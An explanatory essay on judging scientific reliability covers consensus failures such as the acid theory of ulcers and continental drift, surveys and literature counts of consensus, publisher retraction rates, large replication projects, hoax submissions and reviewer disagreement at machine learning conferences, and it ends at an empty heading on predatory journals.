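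For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors mistakenly agreed that excess acid caused stomach ulcers. Miller describes several separate reasons why this consensus lasted. A 1954 paper by Palmer, a prominent scientist, seemed to refute the rival theory that bacteria caused ulcers, and colleagues treated it as definitive. Supporters of the bacterial theory had lower status. Physiologists thought the stomach was too acidic for bacteria to survive. Drug companies sold acid-reducing medicines that patients had to keep taking, and had little to gain from a single course of antibiotics. In 1984 Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacteria and cured himself with antibiotics. He and Robin Warren won the 2005 Nobel Prize in Medicine for their work.

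Miller uses this case against the philosopher Aviezer Tucker, who argued that a large, varied and uncoerced group is unlikely to agree unless it has knowledge. Doctors, physiologists and drug companies had different motives, which all happened to favour the acid theory. Heavy reliance on Palmer's paper also meant that thousands of doctors provided much less independent evidence than thousands of separate judgments would have. With hindsight, the acid theory fails Miller's condition about ignored evidence. A doctor in 1970 would have found this harder to see, because drugs that reduced acid did help ulcers heal, which seemed to confirm the theory.

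Geologists made a similar mistake about continental drift. Alfred Wegener proposed in 1912 that the continents move, and most earth scientists rejected the idea until the mid-1960s. Historians often point to the papers against Wegener at a 1926 symposium of American petroleum geologists, but *American Intransigence* argues that they did not justify rejecting every form of drift. Times Higher Education's *The shifting fortunes of drift*, a review of Naomi Oreskes's history of the dispute, credits an international group of geologists and geophysicists with turning opinion in favor of drift in the late 1960s. Some prominent American academics still rejected it well into the 1970s. Critics writing in 1974 still cited the geophysicist Harold Jeffreys, who believed his law of how rock deforms ruled out the slow churning of the Earth's mantle.

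In both failures, a theory from a neighbouring field seemed to rule out the rival explanation, and researchers then discounted observations that supported that explanation. The effective-number formula cannot correct this kind of shared error. Vickers's test might have exposed the mistake about continental drift, because Arthur Holmes in Britain and Alexander du Toit in South Africa defended the idea between the wars, and opposition was strongest in the United States. But nobody surveyed geologists in 1930 or ulcer specialists in 1970, so we can only guess whether 95% of them would have called the prevailing view an established fact.

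Well-known failures are also weak evidence of how often consensus fails. Inside Science's *Scientific Consensus Is Almost Never Wrong* (2015) presents continental drift as a rare exception, and people remember such cases partly because they are unusual. Estimating the failure rate would require a list of consensus claims drawn up before anyone knew which would survive.

### Ways of measuring consensus

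The most direct way to measure agreement is to ask scientists. Vickers, Adamo and colleagues (2024), in *Development of a novel methodology for ascertaining scientific opinion*, tested a worldwide network for surveying researchers by asking whether science had put it beyond reasonable doubt that a virus causes COVID-19. Durham University's *Professor Peter Vickers uncovers new method to measure global scientific consensus* reports that 6,807 scientists replied, a response rate of 33.9%, and that 93.2% of them agreed. Vickers gave the figure as 95% in an email to Linköping University (2023) and added that consensus is a matter of degree.

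The 93.2% figure falls just short of Vickers's threshold, though few virologists would dispute the claim. However, his test counts only relevant scientists, while the survey included physicists and others outside the field. The wording of a question also affects the results. According to Coda Story, an earlier trial that asked colleagues about the colour of grass set off a philosophical debate and produced almost worthless data. Surveys also miss the two-thirds who do not reply, and a count of answers does not show which respondents have examined the evidence themselves.

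Another method is to count papers. In *Quantifying the consensus on anthropogenic global warming in the scientific literature* (2013), John Cook and colleagues had volunteers rate 11,944 abstracts on climate change from 1991 to 2011. About 66.4% took no position on whether humans were causing global warming, 32.6% endorsed the claim, 0.7% rejected it and 0.3% were uncertain. The famous 97% is the share of endorsements among abstracts that took a position. When Cook and colleagues asked authors to rate their own papers, the share was again about 97%.

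The economist Richard Tol objected that the sample was unrepresentative and the ratings inconsistent, but he accepted that the literature overwhelmingly supports human-caused warming. David Legates and colleagues complained that only 41 abstracts explicitly said humans had caused most of the warming. Their standard is harsh, since researchers rarely use an abstract to restate what their readers already accept, but their count shows that the 97% figure combines strong statements with much weaker ones. Counting abstracts also gives a team that publishes ten papers from one dataset ten times the weight of a team that publishes one.

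Assessment reports rely on expert judgement instead of counting. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, asks teams of scientists to weigh the literature and state how confident they are in each main finding. Outside experts review the drafts, and governments approve the summary line by line. In 2021 the panel called it unequivocal that humans have warmed the climate. Such a report can distinguish firm conclusions from tentative ones much better than a percentage can, but it goes out of date, and having to agree on wording can hide disagreement. Miller describes a 1956 report on atomic radiation from the US National Academy of Sciences, in which leading geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They feared that physicists would otherwise claim authority over radiation safety, and they doubted that the public could cope with uncertainty.

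In medicine, the usual tool is a systematic review with GRADE ratings, which rate the certainty of the evidence for each outcome as high, moderate, low or very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high. Reviewers lower the rating if the trials have a risk of bias, have conflicting results, involved the wrong patients or treatments, or are too small to give a precise answer, or if unfavourable results probably went unpublished. Evidence from observational studies normally starts at low, and reviewers can raise it if, for example, the effect is very large or grows with the dose.

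GRADE measures the strength of evidence separately from the opinions of scientists, and the two can differ. Scientists agreed that smoking causes lung cancer without randomly assigning anyone to smoke. They relied on population studies, animal experiments and chemistry together, and a review of a single kind of study would have covered only part of that case. Reviewers must also use judgement. Miller notes that they can reach different conclusions from the same studies, depending on which version of the medical hierarchy of evidence they use and how they combine trials.

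A recent systematic review is usually the best guide to a new drug, because few doctors will have studied the trials closely enough for a survey of their opinions to add much. For a broad question such as the cause of global warming, an assessment report can combine kinds of evidence that no single review would cover, and a survey can show whether scientists who didn't write the report agree with it.

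### What people mistake for consensus

Scientists often work from an assumption without believing it. Miller distinguishes accepting a claim, which means taking it for granted in one's reasoning, from believing it. In the 18th century, some researchers who described heat as a fluid called caloric thought the fluid was real, while others treated it as a useful device. The refuted hypotheses about 3SUM and shortest paths were also working assumptions, and researchers can derive results from a hypothesis without having evidence for it.

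An official body's policy can also differ from what scientists believe because, like the guidelines on cannabis, it combines evidence with a judgement about costs and risks. For example, regulators may set a limit far below any dose known to cause harm, to leave a margin of safety.

Agreement among most web pages is an even weaker guide. Goldman points out that a rumour becomes no more credible when more people repeat it uncritically. The same is true of a press release repeated on many web pages. Goldman also says that even if creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, they would not deserve more trust, because he thinks they depend more heavily on a few leaders.

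## Retraction and replication records as tests of journals

Goldman suggested that a novice's best evidence about an expert may be the expert's track record. A journal's track record includes how many of its papers have been retracted and how often its findings hold up when researchers repeat the studies with new data. Retraction records cover nearly all of science, but only a tiny share of papers are retracted. Replications test findings much more directly, but they are expensive, so few studies are ever repeated.

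### How often publishers retract papers

*The Retraction Epidemic in Science Across Publishers, Fields, and Countries* (Venturini, Urbinati and colleagues, 2026) covers more than 107 million journal articles and conference papers published from 1992 to 2021. Publishers had retracted about 31,000 of them, or roughly 3 in 10,000. The retraction rate doubled every 5.6 years (95% interval 5.1 to 6.0), reaching 12 in 10,000 for papers published in 2021. In the last decade of data, the median delay between publication and retraction was about two years. The study leaves out later papers because many of their retractions would not have happened yet.

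*Mapping Academic Integrity* (Zhou, Lou and colleagues, 2026) reports a higher average of 11.82 retractions per 10,000 articles, based on nearly 42 million articles published from 2000 to 2024. It uses a different database and later years, and both differences can change a retraction rate severalfold. For articles published in 2022 alone, the rate was 42.58 per 10,000.

Retraction rates differ by about a factor of ten between fields. Zhou and colleagues report 3.49 retractions per 10,000 articles in physics, 14.65 in clinical and life sciences, and 33.97 in electrical engineering and computer science. Venturini and colleagues also found a high rate in computer science but warned that databases index its conference papers inconsistently, which could inflate the figure. Inconsistent indexing can't fully explain the high rate, because Zhou and colleagues counted only articles in indexed journals.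 Some narrow topics have far higher rates than any whole field. Publishers have retracted about 9% of articles in human-computer interaction. Within that topic, articles on AI-enhanced learning have nearly 300 times the average rate, or about 35%.

Publishers differ even more than fields. Oppenlaender (2026), in *How Ten Publishers Retract Research*, compared 46,087 retractions between 1997 and early 2026:

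| Publisher | Publications (millions) | Retractions per 10,000 | Median delay (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindawi | 0.36 | 320.0 | 480 |
| IOS Press | 0.06 | 283.8 | 651 |
| PLoS | 0.40 | 26.8 | 1,568 |
| IEEE | 5.70 | 17.7 | 41 |
| Springer Nature | 7.99 | 9.1 | 643 |
| Taylor & Francis | 3.53 | 6.5 | 758 |
| Wiley | 6.07 | 6.2 | 940 |
| ACM | 0.63 | 5.7 | 189 |
| SAGE | 2.18 | 5.5 | 818 |
| Elsevier | 15.69 | 4.0 | 558 |

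These rates don't show that a reader should trust an Elsevier paper 80 times as much as a Hindawi paper, or a PLoS paper less than an ACM or SAGE paper, because they depend partly on how hard each publisher looks for bad papers. Most of Hindawi's retractions came in 2022 and 2023, after Wiley had bought the company in January 2021 and begun investigating papers from paper mills, businesses that sell fabricated research. A reader who had checked Hindawi's retraction rate a few years earlier would have found little to worry about, although many of the bad papers were already in print.

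ACM, a society of computer scientists, appears to retract too few papers. Its digital library dates from 1997, but its first recorded retraction came in 2020, and 347 of its 354 retractions came from two sets of conference papers that it withdrew together in 2021. It has recorded no retractions for plagiarism or misconduct, though it is hard to believe that none of its more than 600,000 publications contains plagiarism. ACM describes its threshold for retraction as "extremely high", and it keeps an archive of removed works that outsiders cannot inspect.

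### What a retraction rate measures

A retraction rate depends on how many papers are seriously flawed and on how hard anyone looks for the flaws. Let f be the share of papers with a flaw serious enough to justify retraction, and let d be the probability that someone finds the flaw and the publisher acts on it. If publishers never retract sound papers,

retraction rate = f × d

Suppose 1% of the papers in one journal are seriously flawed and the journal eventually retracts a tenth of them. In another journal, only 0.2% are seriously flawed, and the journal retracts half of those. Both have a retraction rate of 0.1%, but the first published flawed papers at five times the rate of the second. About 0.9% of the first journal's remaining papers are flawed, compared with 0.1% of the second's.

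By the same reasoning, a clean record is only weak evidence that a particular paper is sound. If a flawed paper is retracted with probability d and a sound one never is, the likelihood ratio in favour of soundness for an unretracted paper is 1 ÷ (1 − d). That ratio is only about 1.1 if d is 0.1, and only 2 even if d is 0.5. It is lower still for a new paper, because people have had less time to find any flaws.

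Nobody knows d for science as a whole, but there are signs that it is low. Dougherty and Horne (2022), in *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators*, used data from a program that recalculates the p-values in psychology and neuroscience articles from the other numbers reported. About 12.6% of 45,144 articles contained at least one error that changed whether a result counted as statistically significant. Most of the errors made a non-significant result appear significant. Many of these articles would need only a correction, but such errors were still about a hundred times as common as retractions are across science, even at the 2021 retraction rate.

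The rise in retractions is ambiguous for the same reason. Steen, Casadevall and Fang found in *Why Has the Number of Scientific Retractions Increased?* (2013) that retraction took an average of about 50 months for biomedical papers published in or before 2002, but only 24 months for later ones. That is consistent with journals having become quicker to act. However, some of the later papers that would eventually be retracted had not been by the time the study ended, which would make the average delay look shorter than it was. Venturini and colleagues found that retraction rates in the United States had levelled off or fallen while China's doubled every 3.5 years. These trends, too, could reflect changes in research practice or in how closely people check.

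A retraction is much stronger evidence than the lack of one, but it does not always mean that a finding was wrong. Oppenlaender found that 39% of the retractions cited problems with results or conclusions, 31% plagiarism and 26% concerns about data, with many citing more than one reason. A plagiarised paper may report a true result that someone else obtained first. In other cases readers can't tell what went wrong, because the retraction came with little or no explanation, as did more than 9,500 of IEEE's 10,094.

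### Repeating the studies

Replication avoids some of these problems because researchers can choose which papers to test instead of waiting for someone to notice a fault. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published its attempts to repeat 100 studies from three psychology journals. Of the original studies, 97% reported significant results, but only 36% of the replications did, and the replicated effects were on average about half as large as the originals.

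In *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Science Experiments in Nature and Science*, Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018) repeated 21 experiments published between 2010 and 2015 in the two most famous general science journals. Orbiter reported that 13 of them (62%) held up. With so few experiments, the 95% interval for that rate runs from about 41% to 79%.

The largest recent effort is SCORE, a programme funded by DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues, 2026) reports its replications of 274 claims from 164 papers. The papers appeared in 54 journals between 2009 and 2018, in fields from psychology and economics to education and sociology. The replication teams used the original materials where they could and had other researchers review their plans in advance. Their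 samples were usually large enough that they would almost certainly detect an effect as big as the one first reported.

The replications produced a significant result with the same pattern as the original for 151 of the 274 claims, or 55.1%. Some papers contributed several claims, so the team also calculated a rate that weighted each paper equally, which was 49.3%. For another 9.7% of papers the result was significant but in the opposite direction, and for 40.4% there was no clear effect. Rates by discipline ranged from 42.5% in economics to 63.1% in education, but the education figure comes from only 13 papers, and the differences between disciplines could easily be due to chance.

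These figures depend on what counts as success. Tyner and colleagues applied 13 measures and got success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. The highest rate comes from pooling each original study with its replication. This reuses the original evidence, which was always positive because the team selected only positive claims. The lowest rate comes from checking whether the original effect lies within the replication's 95% confidence interval, so a study can fail even if its replication finds a larger effect. Someone who only wants to know whether an effect exists, not its exact size, can reasonably ignore that measure.

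The effect was smaller in the replication for 80% of the papers. The median correlation, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one, fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A correlation of 0.25 explains about 6% of the variation in an outcome, and one of 0.10 explains about 1%. Some shrinkage was likely, because the team picked only positive results, which tend to include lucky overestimates. But a chatbot that repeats an effect size from a single social science paper will still usually overstate it, even if the effect is real.

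Some of the failed replications may have missed real but small effects. The median replication had 545 observations, enough to detect a true correlation of 0.10 only about 65% of the time. A replication may also differ from the original study in a way that matters. Tyner and colleagues give the example of a 2009 experiment on political behaviour that used President Obama. Researchers repeating it today would have to choose among Obama, the current president, and the leader of the participants' own country.

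SCORE also tested whether researchers could get the same results from the original data. According to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026), data were available for only 24% of the 600 papers its teams checked. They tried to reproduce the results of 143 papers and got at least roughly the same numbers for 74%. The figure was 91% when the authors had shared both data and code, but 38% when the teams reconstructed the dataset from public sources. In another test, at least five analysts reanalysed the data from each of 100 papers however they thought best. They reached the original conclusion 74% of the time, no clear effect 24%, and the opposite effect 2%. A reader can check whether a paper's data and code are public without knowing anything about the journal.

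### Predicting which findings will replicate

If people could accurately predict which findings would replicate, a model would not need to rely on a journal's reputation. The New York Times (2026) reports that Adam Russell, then a program manager at DARPA, imagined SCORE producing a kind of credit score for science. The programme collected forecasts for about 3,000 papers in two ways. In Replication Markets, participants bet on the outcomes, and the prices served as forecasts. In repliCATS, groups discussed each claim before making their estimates.

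*Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* (Mody et al., 2026) checked these forecasts against 37 replications. A standard score for such forecasts is the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen claim that replicated had received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen claim that did not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect forecasts give 1. The betting markets and the discussion groups both had a median AUC of 0.76. The markets classified 73% of the claims correctly and the groups 68%, a difference of only about two claims out of 37. The Center for Open Science's announcement gives 76% and 78%, which are the best figures for each method, not the typical ones.

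If forecasters are equally good at spotting successes and failures, an accuracy of 73% means a favourable forecast is about 2.7 times as likely for a claim that will replicate as for one that won't. This is useful but weak evidence, comparable to a p-value of exactly 0.05 in Goodman and Greenland's calculation. People without specialist training can also do better than chance. In *Laypeople Can Predict Which Social-Science Studies Will Be Replicated Successfully*, 233 people without a psychology doctorate predicted whether 27 well-known findings would replicate. They were right 59% of the time, and 67% when they also learned how strong the original evidence was.

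Machines have done worse at identifying which claims will replicate. *Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (Altmejd, Dreber and colleagues, 2019) described statistical models trained on four replication projects and raised hopes that software could do this. But *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) found that SCORE's three automated systems could not distinguish the claims that replicated from those that didn't. Brian Nosek, a leader of the programme, told The New York Times that the software picked up some signal but was not accurate enough to use on its own.

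Newer systems are improving. In 2025 the Center for Open Science launched a public competition in which teams train software on known replication outcomes, then estimate the chance that unseen claims will replicate. *Predicting Replicability Challenge* reports a median AUC of 0.53 in the first round and 0.66 in the second. No entry in the first round scored better than giving every claim a 50% chance would have, but nearly all did in the second. *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* gives a practical reason for the work, warning that AI-generated research could soon overwhelm journals' ability to review submissions.

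### Whether famous journals are more reliable

The best-known evidence against famous journals is a 2011 paper by two microbiologists and journal editors, Ferric Fang and Arturo Casadevall. Retraction Watch's *Is it time for a Retraction Index?* (2011) describes how they calculated a retraction index for 17 journals:

retraction index = 1,000 × retractions from 2001 to 2010 ÷ articles published with abstracts

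The journals' impact factors ranged from 2 to 53.5, and those with higher impact factors had clearly higher retraction indexes. Fang and Casadevall suggested that the rewards of publishing in a famous journal might tempt desperate authors to take shortcuts or commit fraud.

However, more people read famous journals, so errors there are more likely to be found. In the formula above, f might be the same at every journal while d is higher at the famous ones. Fang and Casadevall themselves thought scrutiny explained part of the pattern, according to Times Higher Education's *High-profile titles lead the field in number of retractions*. Retraction counts are also small enough that one person can distort them. A reader pointed out under Retraction Watch's article that eight of the retractions at *Science* concerned a single physicist, Jan Hendrik Schön.

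The neuroscientist Björn Brembs doubts that scrutiny explains much of the link between journal rank and retractions. In *Prestigious Science Journals Struggle to Reach Even Average Reliability* (2018), he argues that if extra readers led to more retractions, they should also lead to more citations, which are much easier to produce. Yet journal rank explains just under 80% of the variation in retractions and only about 20% of the variation in citations. This comparison is unfair because the retraction figure describes whole journals, while the citation figure can only describe individual papers. The impact factor is itself an average citation count, so it would explain more than 20% of the variation in citations between journals. Citations vary enormously from paper to paper, and averaging over a journal removes most of that kind of variation.

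Brembs's better argument is that researchers should set retractions aside and examine the papers that remain. He reviews several attempts to do this:

- In crystallography, *Nature*, *Science*, *Cell* and two other prestigious journals published computer models of molecules that were worse than average, even after allowing for their difficulty.
- In 81 studies linking genes to psychiatric traits, those in higher-ranked journals had smaller samples and exaggerated the effects more.
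- Among 2,671 papers on animal models of disease, those in higher-ranked journals were less likely to report assigning the animals to groups at random.
- In neuroscience, one analysis found no relation between journal rank and statistical power, and another found that power was lower in higher-ranked journals.

Some of the evidence Brembs cites favours higher-ranked journals. They had fewer duplicated images, a common sign of error or fraud. In medicine, two of four studies found that higher-ranked journals published papers meeting more of the criteria for good evidence, and the other two found no difference. Brembs concludes that, on the most cautious reading, reliability doesn't depend on the venue. Some of the measures are also indirect, since a team might randomise its animals and forget to report it.

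Dougherty and Horne's larger study tests several of these ideas together. They found that statistical errors fell from about 4 per 100 tests in journals with the lowest impact factors to just under 2 in those with the highest. A smaller study that Brembs cites, covering 18 journals, found more errors in the higher-ranked ones. Almost all of the improvement in Dougherty and Horne's data occurs between impact factors of 0 and 2, and the error rate barely changes above that. The statistical evidence for significant results was slightly weaker in journals with high impact factors, but the difference was too small to matter in practice.

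Dougherty and Horne also collected 190 replication attempts from 27 journals, of which 80 succeeded. Papers from journals with higher impact factors were less likely to replicate, but the evidence for any relation was weak, with a Bayes factor (the likelihood ratio for one hypothesis over another) of only 1.5. When they left out citations and the number of authors, the evidence slightly favoured no relation, by 2.3 to 1. The evidence against a relation between citations and replication was stronger, at 13 to 1. Citation counts therefore don't seem to help predict whether a paper's finding will replicate, at least in psychology and related fields.

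Differences between fields can look like differences between journals. In the 2015 psychology project, 25% of the findings in social psychology replicated, against 50% in cognitive psychology. In *Psychological Science*, which publishes both, 29% of the social findings and 53% of the cognitive findings replicated. In the two more specialised journals, the figures were 23% for social psychology and 48% for cognitive psychology. A paper's branch of psychology therefore predicted replication far better than its journal did.

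The SCORE replications cannot settle the question, because Tyner and colleagues sampled only fairly prominent journals and did not look for features of papers that predict success. They note that the success rate in less prominent journals might be higher or lower. Another part of the programme did look for predictors. In *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences*, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) report that correlations between the measures of repeatability and other possible signs of credibility had a median size of only 0.08.

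Comparing the 2018 project with SCORE gives a rough estimate of how much publication in *Nature* or *Science* might raise the odds that a finding will replicate. The 2018 project's 13 successes and 8 failures are odds of about 1.6 to 1, while SCORE's 49.3% is almost even odds, so publication in these journals would multiply the odds by about 1.7. This is close to the factor of 1.8 in the earlier example of two hypothetical journals. But the uncertainty in the 2018 figure alone allows a factor anywhere from about 0.7 to 3.9, and the two projects tested different kinds of studies. Dougherty and Horne's data are weak evidence that the true factor is below 1. A model would therefore do best to treat the fame of a reputable social science journal as almost no evidence about whether a finding will replicate.

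Readers have good reason to be careful with a paper from a venue or topic with a very bad retraction record, even before they know anything else about the paper. Hindawi has retracted about 3% of everything it published, and publishers have retracted about a third of the literature on AI-enhanced learning. But most Hindawi papers have not been retracted, so the publisher's name alone does not show that a particular paper is unreliable.

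Favouring famous journals can be especially harmful when a finding has already failed to replicate. Brembs, Button and Munafò (2013), in *Deep impact*, describe a common pattern in which a prestigious journal publishes a striking result and lower-ranked journals later publish replications that find a weaker effect or none. Suppose a model retrieves the original paper and one large replication. If it goes by venue prestige, it will choose the original, although the replication is often the better study. It would probably make the same mistake if it went by citations, because the original is older and more famous.

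### Judging a single paper

The most informative record for one paper is a replication of it. With no bias and the same power and false positive rate as in the earlier examples, a successful replication multiplies the odds that the claim is true by 16, and a failed one multiplies them by 0.2 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.21. A claim that starts at 50% rises to 94% after a success and falls to 17% after a failure. If a claim contradicts a strong consensus and one good paper has raised its probability to 14%, a failed replication lowers it to about 3%.

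Most papers have no replication, so a reader has to fall back on averages. SCORE's figure of about 49% is a reasonable starting point for a positive finding in a prominent social science journal if the reader knows nothing else about it. It does not carry over to physics or to large clinical trials, which use different methods and start from different priors. Even within the social sciences, the average includes claims that were very likely to replicate and claims that almost certainly would not. Details such as the sample size, the exact p-value and how surprising the claim is can distinguish these claims much better than the journal's name. In the 2015 project, for example, findings that the replicators rated as more surprising were somewhat less likely to replicate, although the evidence for this was weak.

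A journal's retraction rate is less useful than its replication rate, because it gives little evidence about a paper the journal has not retracted, and none about whether the effect is as large as reported. A publisher with hundreds of thousands of papers and no retractions deserves some suspicion, because it has almost certainly printed some bad ones.

Checking whether a paper has a retraction notice is quick and can change the answer completely. If the paper was retracted because its data were unreliable, the reader should stop counting it as evidence and return to what the other evidence supported, rather than conclude that the claim is false. When *The BMJ* retracted its trial supporting stem cell treatment for heart attacks, the right response was to return to the earlier view of the treatment, which came from other trials.

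## Hoax papers, predatory journals and other tests of peer review

Retractions and replications test papers that journals have already published. People have also tested the decision to publish, either by submitting papers they knew to be bad or by having two groups of reviewers judge the same paper. In the terms of the odds calculation, an acceptance is worth

likelihood ratio = P(accepted | sound) ÷ P(accepted | flawed)

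If a journal accepted 60% of sound papers and 20% of flawed ones, the ratio of the two acceptance rates would be 3. If it accepted everything, the ratio would be 1, and readers could learn nothing about a paper's soundness from its acceptance. A planted paper gives evidence only about the rate at which the journal accepts flawed papers.

### Four hoaxes

| Test | Submitted | Accepted | Comparison group |
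|---|---|---|---|
| Sokal, 1996 | 1 essay to 1 journal | 1 | None |
| SCIgen, 2005 | 2 papers to 1 conference | 1 | None |
| Bohannon, 2013 | 304 versions of one paper, each to a different open-access publisher | 157 | No subscription journals |
| Lindsay, Boghossian and Pluckrose, 2017–2018 | 20 papers to humanities and social science journals | 7 | None |

In *A Physicist Experiments With Cultural Studies*, the physicist Alan Sokal revealed that the journal *Social Text* had published his parody as a serious essay. The parody claimed that quantum gravity supports progressive politics and connected an axiom about equal sets to liberal feminism. Sokal called the experiment "admittedly uncontrolled", and one acceptance from one submission is compatible with any true acceptance rate from about 3% to 100%. The hoax embarrassed the editors, but it did not test peer review. Ross, who co-edited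 *Social Text*, replied that it was a journal of opinion without peer review, and that publishing the essay was a mistake and an anomaly.

The literary scholar Stanley Fish objected that scholarship depends on trust, so a deception proves little. The philosophers Paul Boghossian and Thomas Nagel answered him in Lingua Franca's *Mystery Science Theater* (1996). They agreed that a reviewer has to trust a report of an experiment, but said that Sokal's essay reported none and that anyone could see its arguments made no sense. They were right, and the distinction also applies to later hoaxes. It is much fairer to blame reviewers for missing nonsense on the page than for missing invented data.

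Three MIT students wrote SCIgen, a program that generates random computer science papers, and sent two of its papers to a 2005 conference that had annoyed them with its emails. According to MIT News' *Prank research paper makes the grade*, the conference rejected one, accepted the other as a "non-reviewed paper", and later withdrew the invitation. This hoax did not get past any reviewers either. An organiser explained in a news story, reposted by the Canadian academic society SAFS, that the reviewers had not replied by the deadline.

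Other people later used SCIgen to pad their publication lists. *Prevalence of nonsensical algorithmically generated papers in the scientific literature*, by Guillaume Cabanac and Cyril Labbé, reports a search that found 243 such papers from 19 publishers. They made up an estimated 75 in every million computing papers. Publishers had retracted 12 and silently removed 34, but still offered the other 197 without a warning. The search showed that published gibberish was rare, at least from this one program, whereas the students' prank had shown only that a conference could accept it.

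The journalist John Bohannon ran a much larger test, described in Science's *Who's Afraid of Peer Review?*. In a fake study, he claimed that a chemical from a lichen slowed cancer cells more at higher doses, although his graph showed the same small effect at every dose. Only the treated cells had been exposed to alcohol, which itself kills cells. Of the 255 journals that reached a decision, 157 (62%) accepted the paper. Only 36 of the 304 submissions drew any comment on the scientific problems, and editors accepted 16 of those anyway.

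Bohannon did not test any subscription journals. He told Retraction Watch, in *Science reporter spoofs hundreds of open access journals with fake papers* (2013), that they often take months to reply and sometimes more than a year. Harnad objected in *The Science "Sting"* (2013) that nobody could blame open access without comparing the two kinds of journal, though he expected that journals charging authors would still have accepted more of the fake papers. The test therefore cannot show that open-access journals are worse than subscription journals.

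The test does allow a comparison among open-access publishers. The librarian Jeffrey Beall kept a list of publishers he considered predatory, and 82% of those that reached a decision accepted the paper. Among publishers in the Directory of Open Access Journals (DOAJ), a list of supposedly credible journals, 45% accepted it. The likelihood ratio for an acceptance is the acceptance rate for sound papers divided by the rate for flawed ones. Since the rate for sound papers can't exceed 100%, the ratio is at most 1 ÷ 0.82, or about 1.2, for Beall's publishers and 1 ÷ 0.45, or about 2.2, for the DOAJ's. It is probably lower for subtler flaws.

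A hoax tests how often journals accept a bogus paper. It cannot measure what share of their published papers are bogus, because that also depends on what authors submit. If 1% of a journal's submissions are bogus and it accepts 62% of bogus and sound papers alike, then 1% of what it publishes will be bogus.

James Lindsay, Peter Boghossian and Helen Pluckrose set out to show that fields such as gender studies would publish absurd or unethical ideas. They reported in Areo's *Academic Grievance Studies and the Corruption of Scholarship* (2018) that journals had accepted seven of their 20 papers by the time journalists' questions forced the three to stop. At that point they were still trying to publish another seven and had given up on six. They expected that at least 10 of the 20 would have been accepted eventually. They often sent a rejected paper to another journal, so 7 in 20 is not the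 acceptance rate per submission. They also sent no comparable papers to journals in other fields, so they could not show that the fields they targeted have lower standards than, say, economics.

Mikko Lagerspetz's *The Grievance Studies Affair Project* (2020) found that journals with higher impact factors were more likely to reject the hoax papers, and that papers supposedly based on data were more likely to be accepted. He also argued that the hoaxers learned to write acceptable papers by following the reviewers' advice. *A Re-Evaluation of the Grievance Studies Affair* (2023) compares the papers with what the hoaxers later said about them. The hoaxers described their paper about dog parks as a proposal to train men like dogs, but the paper calls the training "purely metaphorical".

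These objections undermine the claim that the journals endorsed outrageous ideas, but they don't excuse the reviewers of the dog park paper, whose author claimed to have inspected the genitals of nearly 10,000 dogs while questioning their owners. Reviewers could not have checked the data, but they could have asked whether anyone had really done this. The journal instead honoured the paper as one of 12 leading pieces in its field, and a social media account first drew wide attention to it.

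### Judging the same paper twice

*Publishing Without Journals* (2026) describes a study published in 1982 by the psychologists Douglas Peters and Stephen Ceci. They took 12 published articles, replaced the authors' prestigious affiliations with invented obscure ones, and sent each back to the journal that had printed it. Only three of the 38 editors and reviewers recognized the resubmissions. Nine articles went through review again, and the journals rejected eight, mostly for serious flaws in their methods.

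Peters and Ceci's study doesn't prove bias against obscure institutions, though people often cite it as proof. They resubmitted no papers under the original affiliations, so they had no comparison group. The journals normally rejected about 80% of submissions. If the journals had decided at random at that rate, the chance of eight or more rejections out of nine would have been 44%, so the result could have occurred without bias. Better evidence for bias comes from WSDM 2017, a computer science conference where two sets of reviewers judged the same papers. Reviewers who could see the authors' names favoured famous authors and institutions more than those who could not.

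The largest tests of consistency took place at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. In 2014 the organisers gave about a tenth of the submissions to two separate committees. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that the committees disagreed about 43 of 166 papers. The organisers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, without telling the reviewers. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that the committees disagreed about 203 papers, or 23%. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced 35% disagreement.

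The overall figure understates how unreliable an acceptance is, because both committees rejected most of the papers. In 2021, one committee rejected 50.6% of the papers that the other accepted, and accepted 14.9% of those that the other rejected. A committee was therefore about 3.3 times as likely to accept a paper that the other accepted as one that the other rejected (49.4 ÷ 14.9). That is clearly better than chance, but an acceptance is weak evidence even about what a second committee would think.

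The two committees did not agree more when they were more selective. The conference highlights its best papers as talks or "spotlights". One committee chose 29 papers for this and the other chose 25, but only three papers were on both lists. These labels therefore deserve little extra weight.

Other conferences show similar disagreement. In *The Review Lottery*, Huang (2026) used 134,912 reviews from ICLR, another machine learning conference, to estimate that two committees would disagree about 20–25% of papers. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) analysed reviews of 26,731 submissions to 46 conferences in several fields. When one reviewer scored one paper above another, an independent reviewer agreed 61% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

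It is less clear that reviewing has become more arbitrary. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (2026) cites an estimate that a paper accepted at ICLR in 2017 had a 75% chance of being accepted again if re-reviewed, compared with 66% for one accepted in 2020. Huang found that disagreement rose by 0.62 percentage points a year with the number of reviewers held constant. Including papers their authors had withdrawn cut the rise to 0.21 points a year, which could easily be due to chance.

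Cortes and Lawrence point out that two committees could agree perfectly by counting each paper's references, so agreement would not prove that they were right. They estimate that, after adjusting for harsh and generous reviewers, about half of the variation in reviewers' scores reflected personal opinion. Among accepted papers, scores had almost no correlation with later citations (0.05). Among rejected papers that appeared elsewhere, higher scores did go with more citations. They conclude that reviewers were good at spotting poor papers but not at picking out the best ones. These findings are only indirect evidence about whether the papers were correct.

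### Predatory journals

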